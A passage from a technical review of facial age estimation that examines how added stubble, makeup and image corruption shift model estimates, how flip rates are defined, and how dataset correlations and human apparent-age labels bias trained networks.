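| SigLIP2 | 16.2 | 28.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.1 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Average | 20.8 | 9.9 | 4.8 | 2.5 |

The first three models are specialised image networks. MetaCLIP2 and SigLIP2 were trained to match pictures with text, then fine-tuned to sort faces by age. The last two are general vision-language models. On individual collections, the flip rate for stubble ranged from 0.2% (LLaVA-1.6 on Adience) to 61.4% (MiVOLO on FairFace). Stubble raised the age estimates by 2.9 years on average, and MiVOLO's by 6.8 to 8.6 years depending on the collection.

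Both studies found that general vision-language models react less to facial hair than specialised networks do. In the second study, much of the difference comes from MiVOLO, which received only the face, without the body it can normally use. This may have made it rely more on the stubble.

Models also differ in which cue affects them most. On UTKFace, lipstick raised SigLIP2's estimates by 8.6 years and ViT-Age's by 0.3 years. A model that hardly reacts to one cue may react strongly to another, so testing a single cue is a poor way to predict how a model will respond to others.

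Stubble had a flip rate of 20.8%, compared with 2.5% for a moustache. Stubble is a fine texture of small dark marks over much of the lower face, while a moustache is a compact dark shape on the upper lip. The networks might respond to texture more than to shape, but the difference could also come from the larger area that stubble covers. Area cannot be the only factor, since lipstick covers little of the face and had a flip rate of 9.9%.

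The researchers also made more realistic versions of the four changes with an image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.

| Added cue | Flip rate, drawn | Flip rate, generated | Mean shift, drawn | Mean shift, generated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beard or stubble | 20.8% | 36.3% | +2.9 | +6.5 |
| Lipstick | 9.9% | 8.8% | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| Eye makeup | 4.8% | 9.8% | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Moustache | 2.5% | 15.7% | +0.1 | +2.3 |

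The generated moustaches had about six times the flip rate of the drawn ones, so the drawn moustache probably had a small effect partly because it looked crude. The generator may also have altered the skin around the hair, which would add other cues. A better test of texture would put the same small dark marks on an equally large area where hair does not grow, such as the forehead, and compare them with a smooth dark patch on the lower face.

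On the FairFace collection, stubble had a flip rate of 19.2% for girls and 17.9% for boys, although girls do not normally grow facial hair. This suggests that the networks do not treat stubble simply as a sign that a boy has matured. They may be reacting to fine dark detail in general. However, the girls' original estimates could have been closer to 13, in which case a smaller shift would have flipped them.

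### What the two flip rates count

The 47% for beards in the first study and the 20.8% for stubble in the second are not comparable, because the studies differ in their edits, the children's ages, the age limits and the faces used to calculate the rates. Shen and colleagues divide by all the faces that a model first judged under 18, including those of people who were actually 18 to 21. Sarridis and colleagues divide only by the children under the limit whom the model judged correctly.

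Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model judges 100 people to be under 18 from their faces, of whom 80 are minors and 20 are young adults. After an edit, it judges 30 of the minors and 15 of the adults to be 18 or over, so its decisions about those 15 adults are now correct. The flip rate is 45/100 = 45% under the first definition and 30/80 = 37.5% under the second.

Both definitions leave out minors whom the model classified as over the limit before any edit. DEX initially classified only 57 of the 329 people as under 18, so it must have classified at least 111 of the 168 minors as adults. Its 69% flip rate for beards, the highest of the eight models, therefore describes a small group of faces. A model can also have a low flip rate even if its estimates change a lot when the cue is added, because its original estimates were far below the limit. The signed shift avoids this problem and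 is the better measure of how much a model uses a cue.

### Makeup: many flips but no average shift

In the first study, makeup left the average estimate unchanged but had a flip rate of 37%, higher than that of wrinkles or grey hair. Shen and colleagues explain that makeup selectively pushes estimates from just below 18 to just above it. They report that 74% of the estimates moved by no more than 3 years, while 11% rose by an average of 5.9 years, from an average starting estimate of 15.9.

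This explanation is incomplete. A jump of 5.9 years in 11% of cases adds 0.65 years to the average change. For that average to stay near zero, the other 89% of estimates must have fallen by about 0.7 years on average. Makeup must therefore have lowered many estimates, but the flip rate leaves these out because it includes only changes from under 18 to 18 or over. There is also no obvious reason why a specialised network would treat 18 differently from any other age, since it is not given the limit.

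Random variation would produce the same pattern. Suppose a model estimates an age of 16 for 40 people and 20 for another 60, and an irrelevant edit moves each estimate up or down by 3 years at random. Half of the 40 move from 16 to 19, which gives a flip rate of 50%. Half of the 60 move from 20 to 17, but the flip rate doesn't include them. The average shift is zero, and the number of people estimated to be under 18 rises from 40 to 50.

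A rough calculation suggests that random variation could explain about half to two thirds of the 37% flip rate. If the shifts follow a normal distribution around zero and 74% of them are within 3 years, their standard deviation is about 2.7 years. About 25% of the faces would then flip if the original estimates below 18 were spread evenly between 14 and 18, and about 18% if they were spread evenly between 12 and 18. The real shifts may not follow a normal distribution, and faces near the limit may vary more than others.

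The results for grey hair also suggest that general noise from the editing process is not enough to explain the flips caused by makeup. Among the specialised networks, grey hair had a flip rate of only 20% despite raising the average estimate by 0.9 years, whereas makeup had a rate of 39% while slightly lowering the average. If the editor had disturbed every picture to the same extent, grey hair should have caused at least as many flips. Something particular to the makeup edit must have made the estimates more variable. It could be the makeup itself or unintended changes to the face, which the editor was less likely to alter when it recoloured the hair.

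Makeup could also have a real effect that differs from face to face. *Assessing the Influencing Factors on the Accuracy of Underage Facial Age Estimation* (2020) cites a finding that cosmetics can make estimates too low by hiding wrinkles and dark spots. When people judge age, the direction of the effect depends on the age of the face. *Your ID, please?* (Davis and Attard‐Johnson, 2022) cites research by Russell and colleagues in which makeup made 20-year-old women look 1.4 years older but women of 40 and 50 look 1.5 years younger. In the paper's own experiment, real makeup also made women aged 18 to 21 look older. One suggested reason is that people associate makeup with adulthood. An estimator that had learned to associate makeup with adulthood and clear skin with youth might raise its estimate for one teenager and lower it for another whose makeup covers blemishes.

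Repeating the makeup edit several times on each face would help separate these explanations. If the same faces gained years every time, the effect would be real, and if the faces that gained years varied, it would be mostly random.

Neither study includes a control edit that changes nothing relevant to age. The first study needs one more than the second does, because its editor generates a whole new picture and may make unrequested changes. Its control could be to put every photograph through the editor without adding a cue. For the drawn overlays, the control could be a mark of the same size and darkness that is unrelated to age. Either control would probably flip the result for some faces. In a 2024 demonstration, NIST ran frames from a phone video of one of its employees through six age-estimation algorithms, and their estimates varied by a few years from frame to frame.

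The second study reports the share of children judged correctly before and after each edit, which partly substitutes for a control. The moustache had a flip rate of 2.5%, but the average share judged correctly stayed at about 88%. Roughly 2% of all the children therefore moved from right to wrong, and about as many moved the other way. With stubble, about 17.5% moved from right to wrong and less than 1% from wrong to right, an imbalance that random variation around zero cannot explain.

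Flips can cancel out on average without being random. On UTKFace, the drawn moustache raised the share of children that MiVOLO judged correctly from 80.4% to 86.7% but lowered ViT-Age's share from 84.9% to 78.7%, so the two models apparently reacted to it in opposite ways.

### Mistake or reasonable inference?

Facial hair is good evidence of age. *Premature Moustache As Presenting Symptom of Nonclassic Congenital Adrenal Hyperplasia* (Massa, Gillis and Schwartz, 2011) reports that it begins to grow in boys at an average age of 14.9 years, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If these ages follow a normal distribution, about 10% of boys have some facial hair by 13 and 0.5% by 11. The first hairs appear at the corners of the upper lip, so stubble over the whole lower face is even stronger evidence that a boy is over 13. An age estimator that ignored facial hair would discard useful information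 about most faces.

If a model is meant to estimate apparent age, adding a convincing beard to a face may change the right answer, just as adding grey hair does. To know how much of the change in a model's estimate is a mistake, researchers would need people's age estimates for the same edited pictures, and neither team collected them.

If the target is chronological age, any years an edit adds to a correct estimate are an error. False evidence can mislead any method that relies on appearance, but that is a better excuse for misjudging a bearded 17-year-old than a small child. The children in the FairFace tests were aged 3 to 9, when natural stubble is almost unheard of and the proportions of the face are clear evidence of childhood. Yet when stubble was drawn on the faces MiVOLO had originally classified correctly, it classified 61.4% of them as 13 or over. An estimator that combined the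 cues sensibly would have treated the stubble as suspect. The information needed to do so was probably present in the networks, since retraining a small classifier on their frozen features greatly reduced the flips.

Whether it is reasonable to rely on stubble also depends on where the estimator is used. Suppose 1,000 people go through an age check, of whom 200 are under 13, and 160 of the 800 older people have stubble. If none of the children have stubble, everyone who has it is at least 13. If 40 of the children draw it on, 20% of each group appear to have stubble, and it no longer helps to separate the groups unless the estimator can tell real stubble from drawn. The same rule could therefore be sound for sorting family photographs but a shortcut at an age check, where people have a reason to look older.

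The evidence that the models rely too heavily on wrinkles is weaker. Adding wrinkles typical of middle age to the faces of teenagers and young adults raised the age estimates by only 1.5 years, so the estimates depended mostly on the rest of the face. A larger increase might be justified if an otherwise young face really had lines that deep.

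## Correlations built into face datasets and age labels

A network can learn a shortcut only if the cue predicts the label in its training data. That correlation can come from how the pictures were chosen, who labeled them, or the circumstances in which they were taken.

### Hair colour and gender in CelebA

CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, labelled for attributes such as blond hair, glasses and smiling. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used it for what has become a standard test, in which the target attribute is hair colour (blond or not blond) and the spurious cue is gender, taken from the label "Male". Other papers reverse these roles. In *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022), for example, hair colour defines the groups, and "Male" is one of 23 attributes the model predicts.

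Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, list the number of pictures in each group.

| Pictures | Blond men | Blond women | Other men | Other women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| For training | 1,387 | 22,880 | 66,874 | 71,629 |
| For validation | 182 | 2,874 | 8,276 | 8,535 |
| For testing | 180 | 2,480 | 7,535 | 9,767 |

With ordinary training (ERM), Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet-50 classified 94.8% of the test pictures correctly. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and cue where it did worst, was 41.1%. That group was blond men, and the model classified 74 of the 180 correctly. The 106 errors make up 0.5% of the test pictures, so they hardly affect the overall accuracy. Because there are so few blond men, chance could move the 41.1% by about 7 percentage points in either direction.

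The network classified at least 99.9% of every group correctly in the training set, including the blond men. This success did not carry over to new blond men, so the network had probably memorised many of those in the training set individually. A strong penalty on large weights prevented this memorisation but did not improve accuracy for the worst group, which was 40.4% in training and 37.8% in testing. Other training methods can raise that accuracy considerably.

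Gender changes how much evidence from the hair a network needs to guess "blond", although "not blond" is the better guess for both men and women when gender is the only clue. In the training set, the odds of being labelled blond are 22,880 to 71,629 (0.32) for a woman and 1,387 to 66,874 (0.021) for a man. Suppose a picture shows light hair that is five times as likely to appear on a person labelled blond as on anyone else. The odds rise to 1.6 for a woman, a probability of 61%, but only to 0.10 for a man, a probability of 9%, so the best guess for the same hair is "blond" for the woman and "not blond" for the man.

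This use of gender reduces the average error on pictures with the same proportions of blond men and women as CelebA. It becomes a mistake when blond hair is equally common among men and women, or when errors about blond men matter as much as errors about everyone else.

Gender is also easy for a network to extract. Luo and colleagues used CLIP features to group the pictures in each hair class into clusters of similar-looking images. The clustering used no gender labels, but on average 98.2% of the pictures in a cluster showed people of the same gender. With ResNet-50 features, the figure was 87.4%. Always guessing the more common gender in each hair class would be right for only 58% of the pictures.

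The network may not be using gender itself. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that recognising gender involves weighing many simpler features, none of which has to be exclusive to one gender. Some of these features describe the hair. *Decompose-and-Compose* (2024) counts wavy hair in 46% of the blond people in CelebA and 29% of the others. The researchers also noticed, by looking through the pictures, that short hair occurs more often with darker colours. If the network had learned that short hair is rarely blond, it would fail on many blond men and on blond women with short hair, and the four groups in the table would not reveal this.

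Some of the apparent errors may come from the labels. *SpurLens* (2025) describes the labels as noisy and shows pictures in which the hair colour is unclear even to people. It also tested whether Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model with no special training for this task, could identify blond hair. The model agreed with the label for 96.6% of blond men and 98.3% of blond women, so most pictures of blond men contain usable evidence of their hair colour. But it also called 18% of the non-blond men and 25% of the non-blond women blond. It evidently applies the label more broadly than CelebA's annotators did, which makes high agreement on blond people easier to reach.

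### A dataset that links age to gender

*BiaSwap* (2021) introduced bFFHQ, a dataset deliberately built with a similar correlation between age group, the target, and gender, the cue. Most of the young people, aged 10 to 29, are women, and most of the old people, aged 40 to 59, are men. The training set has 19,200 pictures. *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (2024) reports that 0.5% break this pattern, which would be about 96 pictures.

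A network that predicted age from gender alone would be right on 99.5% of the training pictures. On a test set with equal numbers of young and old men and women, it would be right half the time, and it would be wrong on every picture that breaks the training set's link between age and gender. The 2024 paper tests only on these pictures, because a biased network can still classify the rest correctly.

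Such a strong correlation is unlikely in an ordinary face collection, but it shows that whether a cue suggests an older or younger person can depend on the dataset. Makeup would usually suggest that a person is not a child, but in bFFHQ it would suggest that the person is under 30, because most of the women in the dataset are.

### How human guesses differ from chronological age

Age labels can be biased even if the pictures are balanced. Foitos and colleagues used photographs from APPA-REAL, which gives each person's chronological age and the average guess. Averaging removes most of the random variation between guessers but none of the errors they share. The average guess is still 6.0 years from chronological age.

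*From apparent to real age* (Clapés, Bilici and colleagues, 2018) added labels for gender, ethnicity, makeup, expression and whether the photograph was old or modern, then compared the guesses with chronological age in each category.

| Attribute | How guesses compare with chronological age | Limits of the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | Women: too high up to about 20, then too low. Men: too high up to about 35, then too low | Women also wear more makeup and smile more in these pictures |
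| Makeup | Too high for people under 24, too low for people over 27. Much smaller errors without makeup | 1,644 of the 1,661 people with clear makeup are women |
| Ethnicity | Lower for Asian people aged 15 to 55 than for other groups. Higher for African and African American people up to 25 than for Caucasian people | 88% of the faces are Caucasian, and the guessers' ethnicity is unknown |
| Expression | Smaller errors for neutral faces than for other expressions | One person labelled all the expressions |
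| Age of the photograph | Too high in old photographs | Only 601 old photographs |

People judged girls aged 13 to 18 to be about 5 years too old, the largest consistent error that Clapés and colleagues report for young people. An error of that size would put a typical 14-year-old girl above an age limit of 18.

The effects of makeup and gender are hard to separate. Nearly everyone with makeup is a woman, while 73% of the people without it are men, so comparing the two categories largely means comparing women with men. A better test would compare the dataset's 1,345 women without makeup with women of the same age who wear it. Even that would not isolate the effect of makeup, because women who choose to wear it may differ in other ways.

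The result for old photographs is closest to the example of the grainy portrait. Grain or faded colour might make people look older, but so might dated clothes and hairstyles. Makeup is also about twice as common in the old photographs (39%) as in the modern ones (20%). A network that overestimates the ages of people in old photographs by as much as the human guessers did is wrong only if it is meant to predict chronological age, whatever the reason for their guesses.

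### What a network learns from the guesses

A network trained to match people's average age guesses will tend to reproduce their shared biases. If people overestimate the ages of teenage girls by 5 years, the estimate that best matches their guesses will also be 5 years too high.

Jacques Junior, Ozcinar and colleagues (2019), in *On the effect of age perception biases for real age regression*, trained a network on the age guesses in APPA-REAL and compared its estimates with both apparent and real age. The table gives the network's mean absolute error (MAE) in years.

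| Faces | Error against guesses | Error against chronological age | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 7.46 | 8.29 | 0.83 |
| Women | 7.59 | 10.05 | 2.46 |
| No makeup | 8.10 | 9.05 | 0.95 |
| Makeup | 6.40 | 9.30 | 2.90 |
| Asian | 7.12 | 8.27 | 1.15 |
| Caucasian | 7.58 | 9.25 | 1.67 |
| African and African American | 6.93 | 9.65 | 2.72 |
| Neutral | 7.67 | 8.86 | 1.19 |
| Happy | 7.35 | 9.28 | 1.93 |

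The network predicted people's guesses of women's ages nearly as well as their guesses of men's ages, but its error for chronological age was 1.8 years larger for women. It predicted guesses unusually well for people wearing makeup, perhaps because few of them are children or very old, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers compared its estimates with chronological age. These results are consistent with the network having learned apparent age, even where it differs from chronological age.

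Clapés and colleagues trained a weaker network twice, once on guessed ages and once on chronological ages. Its error in predicting chronological age was 1.5 years larger for women than for men after training on guesses, and 1.7 years larger after training on chronological ages. Correct labels therefore did not remove the gap, probably because the women's appearance in these photographs was poorer evidence of their age. A shortage of women in the training data cannot be the reason, since 49% of the faces are female.

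Networks trained on other data show a similar gap. SwinAge, the model in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, was trained on Indian identity photographs labeled with recorded ages. Its MAE was 3.10 years for women and 2.79 for men, and the differences were largest between ages 15 and 20. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (2020) found that the gap grew with age in a collection of celebrity faces. It suggests makeup and plastic surgery as causes but does not test either.

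Despite their biases, guesses can be better training labels than chronological ages, even for estimating chronological age. Training on guesses reduced the error from 14.6 to 13.6 years for Clapés and colleagues and from 10.4 to 9.2 years for Jacques Junior and colleagues. With a better network design, the improvement for Jacques Junior and colleagues shrank to 0.4 years (from 7.9 to 7.5). Guesses give the network a more consistent signal because people who look alike receive similar guesses but can have very different chronological ages.

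Clapés and colleagues also tried to correct the biases after training by adding the usual difference between chronological age and the guesses to each estimate. Using the same age-dependent correction for everyone reduced the error from 13.6 to 12.1 years. Using a separate correction for each level of makeup reduced it to 11.8 years, so accounting for makeup added little to the general correction for age.

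Even that benefit is doubtful. In one of the paper's examples, the network estimated a 60-year-old to be 27, and the correction added 10.1 years. The network's estimates for people in their late twenties are close to correct on average, so a correction based on the estimate of 27 should have been small. The researchers seem to have chosen the correction using the person's chronological age, which would put part of the answer into the corrected estimate.

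The 2026 SwinAge results show that a network can follow apparent age even when most of its training labels are recorded ages. On APPA-REAL, SwinAge's error was 4.75 years against chronological age and 4.22 against the average guess. The paper concludes that the model tracks perceived age, but any estimator that works from appearance should come closer to apparent age, because two people who look the same can differ in chronological age. The result does not establish that SwinAge shares the guessers' biases about makeup or gender.

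Overall averages can hide such biases. Foitos and colleagues report that apparent age in APPA-REAL matches chronological age quite well on average. This is compatible with Clapés and colleagues' results because guesses too high for young people offset guesses too low for older ones.

Recorded ages can also be wrong. SwinAge learned from people's declared dates of birth, and its purpose is to find false declarations. An Indian government audit found 57,394 people under 60 receiving old-age pensions. If many people in the training set had overstated their age to qualify, the network would learn to add years to the faces of people in their late fifties. Its measured error would not reveal this, because the test labels would contain the same false ages.

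### Dating a photograph by its contents

*Content Bias in Deep Learning Image Age Approximation* (Jöchl and Uhl, 2023) uses "image age" to mean when a photograph was taken, not the age of anyone in it. Forensic analysts can estimate this from defective pixels in the camera's sensor, which accumulate over the years and leave marks at the same positions in every later picture. A neural network trained to sort photographs by date could learn to use these marks, but it could also use the weather, light and scenery that pictures from the same weeks share.

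Jöchl and Uhl tested which of these a trained network used:

1. They averaged many pictures from the same period. The scenes blurred together, while sensor marks stayed in place.
2. They made three further versions of each average image. One had its minimum brightness subtracted, which kept the structure. Another contained only the average colour, and a third had its fine detail filtered out, which removed the sensor marks.
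3. They gave all four versions to the network. If it used sensor marks, it should still date the first two correctly but fail on the colour-only and filtered versions.

To check the method, they needed a network that could not have learned from scenery. They used the same 400 scenes from the game *Grand Theft Auto 5* for both periods and added real sensor marks, which they had recorded with a camera's shutter closed at two times about four years apart. Only the marks differed between the periods.

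The table gives AlexNet's accuracy on these synthetic images with marks from one camera and on real photographs from ten cameras. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on the synthetic images and 20% of the time on the real ones, which came from five periods.

| Pictures given to the network | Synthetic images | Real photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pictures | 98% | 94% |
| Average images | 100% | 25% |
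| Average images, minimum brightness subtracted | 100% | 20% |
| Average colour only | 50% | 22% |
| Average images, fine detail removed | 50% | 21% |

The synthetic results are what the method should give for a network that uses sensor marks. With real photographs, the network was almost as accurate on the originals but close to chance on the averages, so it apparently relied on something that averaging removes. It also had little sensor ageing to learn from, since only about four months separated the first and last periods and the researchers found no strong new defects in the parts of the pictures they examined.

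Another network, SRNet, provides more direct evidence that scene content matters. For one Nikon camera, it correctly dated 86% of the original photographs and about 80% of the images that contained only an average colour. A uniform colour has no sensor marks, but it can reflect whether the pictures from a period contain more grass or more pavement.

At least one network could use sensor marks. A version of SRNet with an extra layer to suppress scene content correctly dated about 73% of the average images, compared with 50% for guessing. It correctly dated 95% of the originals, so it probably used both sensor marks and scene content.

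Scenery may not be the only shortcut, because the camera settings also changed between periods. On one Canon camera, the average ISO setting, which controls sensitivity to light, was 342 in the first period and 163 in the last. Higher settings produce noisier pictures, and averaging removes random noise along with the scenery. A network could therefore have dated some photographs by graininess that came from the camera settings, not from the ageing of the sensor.

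## Blur, noise and other image corruption

Blurring a photograph removes fine detail without changing the person, and noise adds fine detail unrelated to skin. If an age estimator relies on texture, each should shift its estimates in a predictable direction. Several teams have measured how much worse age estimates become when picture quality drops, but most report only the size of the errors, so there is little evidence about their direction.

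### What corruption does to spatial frequencies

A simple low-pass filter replaces each pixel in a row with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours:

new value = (left neighbour + 2 × pixel + right neighbour) / 4

Suppose a blur filter replaces each pixel with half its own value plus a quarter of the value of each neighbour in its row. If pores make the brightness alternate between 100 and 140, every pixel becomes 120 and the pores vanish. A gradual shadow that runs 100, 110, 120, 130 keeps its values. In general, the filter multiplies the contrast of a pattern by cos²(πk/N), where k is the number of cycles across the image and N is the image's width in pixels. In an image 256 pixels wide, 98.5% of the contrast remains at 10 cycles, 87% at 30, 50% at 64 and none at 128.

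Gaussian blur works the same way but averages over a wider area, with weights that follow a bell curve. The curve's standard deviation, σ, measured in pixels, sets the strength of the blur. In a 256-pixel picture, the blur halves the contrast of patterns that repeat about 48/σ times across the picture, so doubling σ halves that number.

Other kinds of corruption affect skin detail in different ways:

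| Corruption | Effect on real skin detail | False detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Blur | Weakens the finest detail most | None |
| Low resolution | Removes patterns too fine for the pixel grid | Sometimes jagged edges or false patterns |
| Sensor noise | Hides faint detail | Light and dark specks |
| JPEG compression | Removes faint, fine detail | Block edges and ripples when compression is strong |
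| Skin smoothing | Removes detail within the skin but keeps the edges of eyes and lips | Little or none |

Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies on average, while photographs have most of their contrast at low frequencies (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019, *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*). In a made-up example, a portrait has a contrast of 100 at 1 cycle per image, 10 at 10 cycles and 1 at 100 cycles. Noise with a contrast of 2 at every frequency hardly disturbs the outline of the face but is twice as strong as the finest lines in the skin. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low frequencies, although reduced contrast also makes wrinkles fainter.

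### Which way the estimate should move

If an estimator uses fine skin detail as a sign of age, blur, low resolution and skin smoothing should lower its estimates, especially for older people, whose skin has more of this detail. Noise could raise the estimates by imitating wrinkles and pores, though it could also lower them by hiding real ones.

Losing information can instead pull estimates towards the average age, as described earlier, raising them for young people and lowering them for old ones. The table uses the two-cue model from the discussion of predictivity to give a rough idea of the difference, with signed shifts in years. In the model, blur makes everyone's skin look halfway between its real age and 20, and grain makes it look 10 years older. In the last column, the estimator stops using texture and gives more weight to facial structure and the mean age of 40.

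| True age | Blur makes skin look younger | Grain makes skin look older | Estimator stops using texture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | −1.9 | +7.6 | +2.5 |
| 45 | −9.5 | +7.6 | −0.8 |
| 70 | −18.9 | +7.6 | −5.0 |

Blur might affect age estimates by hiding wrinkles or by pulling estimates towards the mean. Either effect would lower the estimate for a 70-year-old, so young faces are the better test. If blurring a 25-year-old's picture raises the estimate, the pull towards the mean is the more likely cause. For grain, old faces are the better test, because false wrinkles should raise a 70-year-old's estimate while the pull towards the mean should lower it.

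An ordinary network has no mechanism for ignoring texture in a corrupted picture, but spreading probability over more ages can have a similar effect. An estimator like DEX assigns a probability to each age from 0 to 100 and takes the weighted average. If corruption leaves 80% of the probability on age 24 and spreads the rest evenly over the whole range, which averages 50, the estimate rises from 24 to 29.2. The same spread lowers an estimate of 70 to 66. The estimated age of the woman in the grainy portrait could therefore rise by several years even if the network did not treat grain as wrinkles.

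Mean absolute error (MAE) cannot distinguish blur that lowers every age estimate from blur that pulls estimates toward the middle of the age range. Suppose an estimator is exactly right about a 25-year-old and a 70-year-old. If blur lowers both estimates by 5 years, the MAE rises from 0 to 5. It also rises to 5 if blur adds 5 years to the younger person's estimate and subtracts 5 from the older person's. Signed shifts can distinguish the two cases, but only if researchers report them by age group, because opposite shifts offset each other in an overall average.

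### Amazon's age estimates under 15 corruptions

By far the largest test is *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (Dooley, Goldstein and Dickerson, 2021). The researchers took 66,662 photographs and applied 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark, at five severities each. They sent the resulting five million images to face-detection services run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Amazon's service also returned an age range, and the researchers used its midpoint as the age estimate. On average, this estimate was 5.9 years from the person's actual age for clean photographs and 8.3 years for corrupted ones.

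Those two figures are absolute errors, but the paper's appendix appears to contain signed ones. It reports a regression on video frames of actors who had stated their own ages. The regression predicts the difference between actual and estimated age from the corruption and from the person's age, gender, skin type and lighting. Dooley and colleagues do not define the sign of this difference, but actual minus estimated age is the more plausible reading. For a clean picture of a lighter-skinned woman in good light, the fitted difference is −7.5 years at age 20 and +17.9 at age 60. On that reading, Amazon's estimates would be about 27 and 42, in line with the usual tendency to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. With the opposite sign, they would be about 12 and 78.

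On that reading, the corruptions changed Amazon's estimates by the following average amounts, in years:

| Type | Signed shift |
| --- | --- |
| Noise | Gaussian −6.5, shot −5.0, impulse −6.6 |
| Blur | Defocus −0.5, frosted glass −0.4, motion −1.6, zoom −4.7 |
| Weather and light | Snow −2.7, frost −0.8, fog −3.3, brightness −0.9 |
| Digital changes | Contrast −4.8, pixelation −0.6, JPEG compression +0.9, elastic distortion +0.5 |

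All four kinds of blur lowered the age estimates, as the texture account predicts, but three of the shifts were small. Noise also lowered the estimates, by 5 to 7 years, whereas grain raised the estimate in the portrait example. Either the noise hid more real wrinkles than it imitated, or it affected the service's estimates for some reason unrelated to texture.

A pull towards the mean could also produce these negative averages. About half of the pictures show people aged 45 or over. If corruption pulls estimates towards an age around 30, it would lower the average estimate for this group even while raising it for the youngest. The regression assumes that each corruption has the same effect at every age, so it cannot test this.

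The shifts are rough estimates. An underestimate of 18 years at age 60 is hard to reconcile with an average error of 8.3 years, so the fitted line may describe older people poorly. Amazon also returns no age for a face it fails to detect. Corruption caused more detection errors for older people in all four photo collections, so the worst pictures of them are probably missing from the age results.

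### DEX under blur, noise and poor lighting

Pacheco Reina, Gutiérrez Menéndez and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Impact of Image Quality in Face Processing Algorithms*, tested DEX on 1,978 photographs from APPA-REAL. They report only MAE, measured against both the average human guess and chronological age. The table gives some of their results, in years.

| Change to the photograph | Error against guesses | Error against chronological age |
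| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 1 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 | 7.8 | 8.7 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 5 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| Gaussian blur, σ = 10 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
| Motion blur, strongest | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| Gaussian noise, weakest (variance 0.01) | 11.8 | 12.7 |
| Gaussian noise, strongest (variance 0.10) | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| JPEG compression, lowest quality | 10.2 | 11.4 |
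| Brightness reduced to half | 7.7 | 8.8 |
| Brightness reduced to a tenth | 12.4 | 13.4 |

The lightest blur slightly improved the estimates. Pacheco Reina and colleagues suggest that some of the photographs were noisy and that the blur reduced the noise. The blur may also have made little difference to what DEX received, because the program shrinks large faces to a fixed size, which removes the finest detail anyway.

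In a 256-pixel picture, a blur with σ = 2 would halve the contrast at 24 cycles per image, within the range where Komes and colleagues' filters removed wrinkles. DEX's error rose by only about 1.2 years at that strength. This is not strong evidence that DEX can estimate age without fine texture, because APPA-REAL photographs vary in size and the same blur removes less detail from a large face than from a small one.

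Even the weakest noise added more than 5 years to the error. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual for such figures, this noise has a standard deviation of a tenth of the full range, which is substantial. The error hardly changed above a noise variance of about 0.06. This could mean that DEX had begun to give nearly everyone the same age, but individual estimates would be needed to confirm it.

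Darkening the images to a tenth of their brightness raised the MAE about as much as a blur with σ = 8. Darkening reduces contrast at every spatial frequency, not just in the fine detail. A large rise in MAE is therefore not specific to the loss of texture, and could occur just because the images differ from those the network was trained on.

### Too few pixels, and too many

*Impact of Image Resolution on Age Estimation with DeepFace and InsightFace* (Jamo, 2025) tested the two open-source programs on 1,000 celebrity photographs resized to seven sizes. DeepFace internally resizes faces to 224 pixels and InsightFace to 112. The table gives the mean absolute error in years.

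| Width of the photograph | DeepFace | InsightFace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 64 pixels | 12.36 | 8.72 |
| 112 pixels | 11.36 | 7.48 |
| 224 pixels | 10.83 | 7.46 |
| 256 pixels | 11.13 | 7.51 |
| 512 pixels | 11.02 | 8.45 |
| 720 pixels | 11.08 | 9.09 |
| 1,080 pixels | 11.22 | 9.76 |

Reducing image size from 224 to 64 pixels raised DeepFace's age error by 1.5 years and InsightFace's by 1.3. Jamo attributes this to the possible loss of wrinkles and skin texture, but the reduction also blurs the shape of the face and makes the face harder for the programs to locate. The increase in error also depends on training. Paplhám and Franc trained a separate network for each image size, which let them measure how much information the small images lacked. DeepFace and InsightFace kept the same weights throughout, so their errors also include any difficulty with an unfamiliar kind of image.

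InsightFace's error rose by 2.3 years between 224 and 1,080 pixels, even though the larger photographs contain more detail. Jamo suspects that the program loses useful detail when it shrinks a very large picture. Shrinking might also create false detail, an effect called aliasing. If a program keeps every third pixel without blurring first, pores that alternate between brightness values of 100 and 140 from one pixel to the next keep alternating, but each now looks three times as wide. Under the texture account, these coarse false pores should raise the age estimates, but the study reports only absolute errors, which don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

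PhotoAgeClock's low estimates for enlarged pictures and high ones for reduced pictures, mentioned earlier, are clearer evidence about direction and fit the texture account.

### Networks that learn from poor pictures

Blur should have less effect on an estimator trained on blurred faces, because missing wrinkles are then no longer a sign of youth. In *Hallucinating Very Low Resolution Face Images to 16x magnification*, Kim and Choi (2020) trained a network on faces reduced to 8 × 8 pixels. Such a picture can hold at most 4 cycles across its width, so it contains no wrinkles. The network was trained to help decide whether someone was over or under 40, and it was right for 79% of the pictures. Always answering "under 40" would have been right for about 70%.

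The network judged 43% of the people aged 40 to 89 to be under 40, but only 11% of the younger people to be over 40. Smooth-looking skin could explain this imbalance, but so could the training set, where most people were under 40, so "under 40" was the better guess whenever a picture was unclear. The results also lack a comparison with sharp pictures of the same people.

Kim and Choi then used software to enlarge the faces to 128 × 128 pixels. They report that one leading method smoothed the skin so much that people looked far younger than they were, though they judged this by eye. If they are right, a lower estimate for a smoothed face is a mistake only when the target is chronological age rather than apparent age.

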